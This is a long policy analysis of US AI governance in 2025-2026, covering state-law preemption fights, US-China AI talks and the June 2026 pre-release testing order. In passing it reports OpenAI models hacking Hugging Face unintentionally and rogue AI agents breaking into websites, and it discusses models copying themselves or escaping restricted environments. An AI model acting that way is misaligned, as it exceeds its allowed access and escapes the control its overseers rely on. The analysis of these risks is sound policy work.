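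In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The filing is hard to reconcile with the promise to spare consumer protection, and it concerned deepfakes, one of the dangers Republican senators had cited a year earlier.

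### Pressure on Republican legislators

The White House had more effect by contacting state legislators directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, had introduced HB 286, which would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

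The Utah bill was already dead when more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states protested in a letter to Trump on 3 March. They pointed out that his own order exempted some kinds of state law, according to the law firm Mintz in *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) quotes them defending bills "aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs" as well as bills to protect children, and calling such laws consistent with conservative principles.

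Two more Republican bills changed that spring. In Nebraska, Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083 dealt with risk management and transparency. In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager's SB 2171 covered both large frontier models and companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. Both bills originally resembled laws in California and New York, two states run by Democrats. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that sponsors narrowed both bills to chatbots after White House officials spoke to legislators in each state. Yager told a committee on 7 April that a phone call that morning had led to an amendment. He said his bill no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer" and now covered "only chatbots".

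These edits show more clearly than the speeches which rules the White House objected to. It accepted rules on how chatbots treat children but resisted duties for the developers of the most capable models. In these two states, Republican legislators proposed rules on frontier models and a Republican White House had them removed, the opposite of what one would expect from the partisan reading.

Their motives were mixed, though. At a March hearing, Yager had introduced his bill mainly as a way to protect children and told stories of families harmed by companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. He may have cared much less about the frontier provisions, which would explain why he gave them up so quickly.

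The Next Web (2026) reported that one Republican bill sponsor held out on principle. He thought defending states' rights was especially important under a Republican president, because it would show that the principle wasn't partisan. His bill covered only developers that used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, the same threshold as Biden's former reporting requirement, and capped penalties at $1 million.

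The White House lobbied in at least six Republican-controlled states, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the business news site PYMNTS: Florida, Utah, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana. In Missouri, officials discussed softening a bill that would have made an AI system's owner or operator responsible for the harm it caused, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), published by a conservative news site. Florida's House refused to advance the "AI Bill of Rights" proposed by Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican. House Speaker Daniel Perez said Trump had made clear that AI regulation was a federal responsibility. DeSantis replied that the federal government wasn't acting.

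In Illinois, where Democrats control the legislature, Republicans joined a nearly unanimous vote for a bill requiring frontier developers to have protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. The bill would also require developers to hire an independent auditor to check that they follow their own policies, which Levy describes as an addition to the California and New York model. Republican votes weren't needed to pass it, so voting for it mattered less than sponsoring such a bill in Utah. Still, very few Republicans voted no, though they could easily have done so.

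### Republican bills on dangerous models

Several Republicans in Congress have sponsored bills about the dangers of frontier models, usually with a Democrat.

| Bill | Republican sponsor | Main content | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, with Richard Blumenthal | Hawley | An Energy Department program to test advanced AI | Listed among the incidents to evaluate |
| "Kill switch" bill, with Ted Lieu | Nathaniel Moran | A shutdown mechanism in powerful models; Homeland Security could order its use | Addressed through shutdown |
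| Bill with Amy Klobuchar | John Thune | Companies test for and report catastrophic risks | Text not public in September 2026 |
| Frontier Act, with Lori Trahan | Jay Obernolte | Public safety frameworks from large developers; preemption for three years | Part of a wider concern with "catastrophic risk" |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn | Consumer and child protection, platform liability, copyright | Not among the main subjects |

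The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is the most explicit. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that it would put into law a program to assess the risk of "adverse incidents", including loss of control, which Lutnick had left off CAISI's task list in June 2025. Hawley introduced the bill that September, a little over six months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the announcement can't explain his interest. He told Roll Call in 2026 that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". In a letter that Solender (2026) obtained for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, the two senators said that swarms of rogue AI agents breaking into public websites had removed any doubts about the danger, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough".

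Moran and Lieu went further by proposing to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down risky AI systems, a power Biden had never claimed. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A shutdown power fairly directly addresses loss of control, but it would only help if officials noticed the problem in time and the system hadn't already copied itself elsewhere.

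Before the reversal, when Biden was president, Thune, now the Senate majority leader, worked with Klobuchar to get a similar AI bill through committee in the previous Congress. Asked in September 2026 whether AI was an existential threat, Thune spoke of "potential consequential risks" and said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", but he also wanted a light touch (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*).

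Blackburn is a poor example of a Republican alarmed by frontier models. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* summarizes her bill as covering children, consumers, liability and intellectual property, concerns similar to those she had raised against the moratorium. A summary that short could omit a provision on loss of control, but she didn't promote the bill as a response to that risk. She said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that Congress should "codify the President's agenda".

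### Where federal preemption stands

In March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework that urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with its approach. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Others wanted states to remain free to regulate. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 June that the White House and its allies in Congress had also relaunched their own effort that month and hoped to win over Blackburn, whose support they had previously lacked.

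None of this had produced a law by the time Congress left for the midterm elections. Democrats won both chambers and will control them from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. Trump could veto one. In December 2026, state AI laws are therefore still in force unless a court or the state itself removes them, much as they were after the Senate vote.

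### The argument over a "hoax"

The split became public in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their companies' products could threaten humanity. One senior Anthropic researcher estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. On Truth Social, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

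More than a dozen Republican lawmakers then told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Tillis, who had cast the only vote for the moratorium, said "It's not a hoax." Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, who was not known as a campaigner on AI, described a "Terminator risk" of losing control, in which AI systems become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan and a Trump ally, as saying that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up.

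Other Republicans agreed with Trump. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would give up the American lead over China. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that many on Capitol Hill distrusted the largest AI companies so much that they saw the warnings as a way to make money. Vance and Sacks had made much the same charge in 2025. Distrust of technology companies, which had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, could therefore also lead Republicans to dismiss catastrophic risk.

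Kight and her colleagues found that the panic in Congress was mostly among Democrats, whose House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted to slow AI development. Democrats also disagreed about what to do, with proposals ranging from a select committee to a ban on superintelligence.

### Surveys of voters by party

Polls show that Republicans and Democrats worry about AI about equally. NOTUS reported that a Pew Research Center survey from the summer of 2025 found Republican voters as concerned as Democratic voters about the use of AI in daily life. In a poll of 2024 voters by YouGov and the right-leaning Institute for Family Studies, more than 40 percent of Trump voters opposed blocking states from regulating AI. A fellow of that institute said that several polls showed Trump voters against such a ban "by a wide margin". NPR reported in March 2026 that Vanderbilt University polling had found more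 Republicans than Democrats in favor of regulating AI.

These polls support only limited conclusions. NOTUS gives neither the exact questions nor the sample sizes, and it omits the share of Trump voters who supported blocking the states, so its figure could describe a majority, a plurality or a minority. Small changes in wording matter a great deal, because people may favor "regulating AI" while disliking a particular regulation. The polls also asked about different things, so they can't show whether Republican opinion changed between 2025 and 2026. Someone who worries about AI in daily life may be thinking of a child's homework or a lost job, so the polls reveal little about how either party's voters regard biological weapons or loss of control. They do count against the claim that Republican voters see AI regulation as a Democratic cause.

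### A divide within the party

From late 2025 on, the sharpest conflict over frontier models was among Republicans. The White House, Cruz and the House leadership wanted to keep states from regulating AI, but many Republican governors, state legislators and members of Congress opposed this. Some of these opponents wanted frontier developers to have duties similar to those in Democratic laws. The conflict over AI discrimination was still between Republicans and Democrats.

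Defenders of the partisan reading can fairly reply that elected Republicans mostly followed the president when they acted on legislation. The Utah bill failed after one letter, and Tennessee and Nebraska removed the provisions the White House disliked. Congress passed none of the Republican bills on dangerous models. Even in September 2026, when Republicans contradicted Trump by name, their senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at that week's policy lunch, and the House went home until after the election. Talking to a reporter also carries little political risk, especially for Tillis, who was retiring.

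The reply is stronger on new safety rules than on preemption. Republicans helped defeat the moratorium in July 2025, against the wishes of Trump's technology advisers, which left California and New York free to pass their frontier AI laws later that year. But removing a clause from a bill is easier than passing a law, which needs both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Party loyalty seems to have limited Republicans' actions on AI risk much more than their beliefs about it.

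## Talks with China and the commitment on nuclear weapons

What American officials told China about AI helps test whether their warnings were partisan, because Chinese leaders had no reason to care whether "safety" sounded Democratic. The test is imperfect, since American voters also hear about summits and a warning to a rival can be a bargaining tactic. Both governments had signed the Bletchley declaration, which acknowledged problems of control, before their first official talks on AI.

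### The Geneva talks of May 2024

At their summit in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed to hold the talks. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists an American team from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, and four bodies responsible for science, economic planning, industry and the internet.

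The meeting was closed, and each government published its own summary. American officials raised China's "misuse of AI", while the Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The Chinese complaint was probably mainly about US limits on chip exports. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the talks produced no joint statement or concrete decisions, and that nobody had expected any.

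Ryan Hass, a former American official who worked on Xi's previous state visit to Washington, later called the meeting "shambolic". He said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that it was diplomatically unprepared and that the two delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Biden's officials had eight months left in office but never held a second round. That gives the shallow reading some support, but China may have been just as reluctant to meet again.

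### The sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed on the need to improve "AI safety" and develop military AI prudently. An official Chinese summary echoed the point about nuclear weapons, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

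Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). He also said nobody feared that AI would soon be given control of nuclear weapons, as Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. But he thought human control was a good place for the two leading AI powers to start.

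The statement required nothing new of the United States. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that the Biden administration already held that a human should stay "in the loop" when informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. China's agreement was new. Sullivan wrote in January 2026 that Chinese officials are inherently skeptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Xi therefore accepted wording that a close partner had resisted, so the statement was slightly harder for him to make than for Biden.

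Biden and Xi's wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before that decision, sensors detect a possible attack, analysts and software assess it, and advisers present options. Afterward, crews carry out the order. A government could keep the promise and still let an AI system interpret the radar data, and a leader with a few minutes to respond might have little information besides the system's conclusion. The American policy that Liang describes is broader because it also covers how leaders get their information and how crews carry out their orders.

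Biden and Xi issued the statement eleven days after Trump won the election, when Biden had 65 days left in office. Chinese officials agreed to it even though they had good reason to wonder whether the next administration would stand by it, since Trump had already promised to cancel Biden's AI order.

### Talks under Trump

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump warned that countries were continuing dangerous research on man-made pathogens. He said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, using an AI system to check compliance. Biden's officials had feared that AI would help someone build a biological weapon. Trump said that AI could be dangerous, but he mainly proposed using it to catch governments that were building such weapons.

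Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, mainly to discuss trade, but official talks on AI did not resume until the following year. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that the two governments agreed to restart them during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xiao, the deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

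A change of party explains only part of that gap, because the gap's first eight months fell under Biden. The timing of the restart fits the relearning explanation, since Mythos had appeared about a month earlier. That summer, Hass said AI's ability to amplify cyberattacks seemed to be among both governments' biggest worries. David Edelman, who discussed the talks with him on the Brookings podcast, instead saw "real nonpartisan continuity across administrations", going back to Barack Obama's complaints to Xi about hacking. Edelman and Hass had spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI between Brookings and Tsinghua, so they had some motive to believe that such conversations matter. Their dialogue did continue while the governments weren't talking.

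The first concrete results came in September 2026, when Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list from China's state news agency, Xinhua. This was more than Biden's officials had achieved in Geneva. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each government would tell the other.

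The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China used "AI" throughout both its list and its account of the leaders' next meeting.

Trump was less enthusiastic about the subject than these results suggest. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that at the same summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That month he also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

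Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, did most of the explaining for the American side. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump's January 2025 orders had contained nothing about pre-release testing.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

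China's account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against the "safety risks" of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view and records no agreement on military AI. Both accounts may be accurate, since official summaries leave out much of what is said. But for now the agreement rests on what one American official said on television, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

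| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange on AI safety; concern about China's "misuse of AI" | Constructive exchange; objection to "restrictions and pressure" |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Echoed the point on nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | The same two results, under the name "AI" |
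| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in all major military actions, according to Bessent | Xi's call for human control; no agreement on military AI |

Bessent's version is broader than the Lima sentence because it applies to every major military action. But the human role in it is weaker, because a person who is "involved" in a decision might only approve what a machine recommends, while a person who controls the decision can refuse.

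Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement in Shenzhen. In the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders did not mention AI, although the statement was an obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence and perhaps include Russia in that commitment.

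That omission is weak evidence of a rejection, because the declaration has only four short points, governments often leave earlier commitments out of later texts, and Russia had opposed this kind of language before. Bessent's principle also implies the Lima commitment, since using a nuclear weapon is a major military action. If his account is right, the Trump administration kept the main idea and extended it to other weapons, without repeating the sentence about nuclear ones.

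This is moderately good evidence for the preservation reading, because the administration was willing to discuss human control with China even though its president disliked guardrails at home. But a treasury secretary's description of a conversation is a weaker commitment than the joint wording of 2024, and it does not apply to the companies that develop frontier models.

### Chinese views of American warnings

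Chinese suspicion of American motives is older than the 2025 reversal. The day after the Geneva talks, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited experts who said that American "hegemony" was undermining cooperation. Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of independent scholars' views. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, quoted China's readout of the talks as taking a "stern stance" on American restrictions. RSIS concluded that the two governments couldn't fully separate talks on AI from the rest of their relationship.

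Xiao's essay, published in September 2026, is more sympathetic. It does not discuss Trump's revocation of the Biden order or Vance's speech in Paris, and it treats the June 2026 order and a presidential memorandum from the same month as signs that the United States takes the danger seriously. Xiao writes that these documents place "AI safety and security firmly within a national security framework". This is close to the preservation reading, except that Xiao presents the national security framing as a recent development rather than something that survived from Biden's term.

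Xiao mainly criticizes American policy as contradictory. American officials want to discuss shared risks, but they also treat China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat and expand sanctions and export controls. When Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao also criticizes Beijing for not publishing its own clear agenda, which leaves the Americans to shape much of the discussion.

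Xiao and the ministry object to what the United States does in the name of AI's dangers, but neither claims that American officials invented those dangers. After Shenzhen, Bessent gave them an example when he called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers were using them, and argued that the best defense was for American companies to keep their lead. Seen from Beijing, CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models could also look like marketing. A warning can be true and still help the country that gives it, and Chinese authorities issue similar ones. Xiao reports that a Chinese government database listed what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

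Xiao advised both governments against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new limits as a test of the improved relationship. Biden had also combined talks with chip limits.

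Xiao's essay is one scholar's view from the following year, so it can't show how Chinese leaders understood the reversal when it happened. China's language changed less than America's. Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control" in Shanghai in July 2026 and repeated the idea in Washington and Shenzhen. But this was as easy for him to say as the London speech was for Harris, and since he faces no competitive election, his consistency is weak evidence of his sincerity.

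### What a foreign government can infer

When one president cancels another's policy, a foreign government learns more about how long American promises last than about whether presidents mean them. Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese officials think there is an 80 percent chance that an American president means a promise. A sincere president keeps it for a four-year term, and an insincere one never keeps it. If they also think a successor is 90 percent likely to continue a promise that the first president kept, they can expect it to hold for 0.8 × (4 + 0.9 × 4), or about 6.1 of the next eight years. If a reversal lowers their estimate of that likelihood to 30 percent, the expected duration falls by almost a third, to 0.8 × (4 + 0.3 × 4), or about 4.2 years, even though their estimate of the president's sincerity hasn't changed.

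A government in that position has reason to make only concessions it can take back, and to ask for benefits that arrive quickly. It should also prefer promises that any successor would want to keep, such as human control over nuclear weapons, since no president is likely to want a machine to decide whether to use them. For the same reason, the Lima sentence was weak evidence of sincerity.

The incident channel may also last, because each country would want a way to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. But it will only work if officials are willing to admit embarrassing failures to a rival. A promise to restrain American AI companies would be much less likely to last, since it would have drawbacks at home and give the next president a reason to cancel it.

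Foreign governments have to watch for changes in US policy within an administration as well as after elections. Between Vance's Paris speech in February 2025 and Bessent's speech in November 2026, the same administration went from dismissing talk of safety to offering China an exchange on testing models before release.

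## The return of pre-release testing in 2026

In November 2026, Bessent offered China an exchange on testing. Only five months earlier, Trump had signed an order inviting American companies to show the government their frontier models before release. The order followed the appearance of a model that its developer had decided not to release to the public.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them that Anthropic gave a preview to only about 50 companies, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Attackers can use a flaw to break into computers until the software's maker writes a patch and the computers' owners install it. A model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them may therefore help attackers more than defenders, unless the defenders get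 to use it first.

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 companies. Officials cited security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers too, but Anthropic denied this. The White House was trying to influence who could use a private company's model before any order had given it a role in such decisions.

By early May the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect government networks, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, so the administration no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word for what the model could do. Before then, a skeptic could have dismissed Anthropic's warnings about its model by citing Vance, who had told governments in Paris to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules.

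The government was also in open conflict with Anthropic. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to accept "all lawful use" of its models in a contract. Platformer described some officials phasing out Anthropic's models while others expanded agencies' access to Mythos. But the problem was no longer limited to Anthropic. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities and that Chinese developers were trying to catch up.

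### The signing that Trump called off

In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order. The options included a formal government review of new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models before release but have no power to block them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that the administration was divided. Economic and technology advisers feared a new policy would complicate releases, while national security officials feared a major cyberattack carried out with AI.

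Some officials, including Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett, publicly compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Taken literally, this meant developers would have had to show a model was safe before releasing it, which Biden had never required. The drafters didn't go that far, and their May draft already contained a clause against compulsory licensing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

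Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office. He called off the signing after what Lennett describes as an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

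He signed a slightly different version twelve days later, without a public ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes. The drafters had cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. They had also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult, which in the draft had named only the head of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who had been Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

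Sacks's reported remark is some evidence for the partisan reading. The draft used almost entirely the language of security and dealt mainly with hacking, yet he linked it to the people he called doomers. But his objection changed little except the number of days, which suggests that by June the White House was less concerned about that label than about a cyberattack.

### How the June 2026 order works

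Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the government's own computers. In it, Trump gives agencies 30 days to make cyber defense a priority and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. He also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found and help distribute patches.

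Section 3 covers pre-release testing. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is above the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether to call it a "covered frontier model".
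3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defenses.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and other news reports described the 30 days as a period before public release. The order places that period before release to the trusted partners, so the public might have to wait longer. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

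Under the final clause of section 3, nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for compulsory approval, but they can still restrict a model under some other law. Lennett reads the clause as forbidding a compulsory approval system, which goes further than its wording.

Companies face no penalty for declining to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis for members of Congress, identifies three ways the process could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might not participate, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse. The text alone is therefore weak as a costly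 signal, although Trump did accept some political damage by signing it against the wishes of allies in the technology industry.

### The two orders compared

| | Biden order, October 2023 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| What developers provide | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
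| Trigger | Mainly the computing power used in training | Cyber capabilities on a classified benchmark |
| Risks covered | All six, with reports on cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication | Cyberattack |
| Lead agencies | Commerce, including NIST, for frontier models | Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security; Commerce consulted |
| Publicity | Thresholds and draft reporting rule published | Benchmark classified |

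The June order only partly returns to Biden's policy, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* called it "a full circle". Biden's order entitled the government to information about frontier models but not to the models themselves, while the June order offers access without requiring any information. The closer precedents are AISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and Biden's October 2024 memorandum, under which the government tested models with the companies' consent. The 2026 process shares two weaknesses that the Congressional Research Service points out in those agreements, which didn't provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer.

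The new trigger is better in one respect, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a fairly small model might be very good at hacking. But a developer could use simple arithmetic to work out whether it had passed Biden's threshold, and nobody outside the government can work out whether a model meets the new one, because the test is classified. Biden's rule also gave officials more warning, because companies had to report when they started or planned to train a large model.

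*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a memo by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before deployment. This overlooks CAISI's earlier evaluations, though the order was the first time Trump himself had asked for such testing.

### What the order leaves out

A model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. The order doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, though both were on CAISI's list of tasks and in the Action Plan. It also doesn't mention loss of control or use the word "safety". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is less careful with its wording, promising "the best and safest tech" where the order promises "the best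 and most secure technology".

Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This assumes a person is behind the attack. If an AI agent broke into a system without anyone telling it to, there might be nobody to prosecute.

Testing for hacking is still relevant to loss of control, because a model would probably need some of the same skills to escape a restricted environment. The benchmark could help show whether a model is able to escape, but it isn't designed to show whether the model would try.

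Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires that AI systems adopted by national security agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. Like the Action Plan, the memorandum treats control as a quality the government needs in the tools it uses. It doesn't address whether models that companies sell to other customers, or run only internally, are controllable.

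### How voluntary the process was

Ten days after Trump signed the clause on licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. In this case they forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

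On 26 June, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release, which Altman called "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries mainly about secrecy and favoritism. Officials could, for instance, hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one.

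Some people on the right also doubted that the process was voluntary. Adam Thierer of R Street, who had criticized Biden for making AI law by decree, now complained of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'", in a comment Lennett quotes. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, complained that the order was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans".

The events of June support Thierer more than Sanders. Within a month of ruling out licensing, the administration had affected the release of models from two leading American developers, which Biden's officials had never done. It is hard to call this an ordinary licensing system, though, because a license normally comes with published standards and a way to appeal.

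The delay of GPT-5.6 was shorter and attracted less attention than the controls affecting Anthropic, but it is better evidence that officials took the danger of AI seriously. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, so it may have minded very little that the controls hurt the company. It had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, and delaying an American company's product for about twelve days went against the policy of dominance.

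### The secret framework

Agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. The White House said it had met the deadline but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the framework as a way to test the hacking capabilities of advanced American models.

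The June order calls for a "classified" benchmark but not a classified framework. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train a model to do well on published tests, and attackers could learn from them. The framework covers how a developer approaches the government, what access it provides and how the two choose partners, and officials could probably have published most of that without helping an attacker.

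The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies on 4 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) said the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy. Members of Congress complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

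Vance's warning about rules that favor incumbents applies better to the secret framework than to the Commerce Department's draft reporting rule. Anyone could read the draft rule, but in 2026 it was the largest developers who knew what the government expected.

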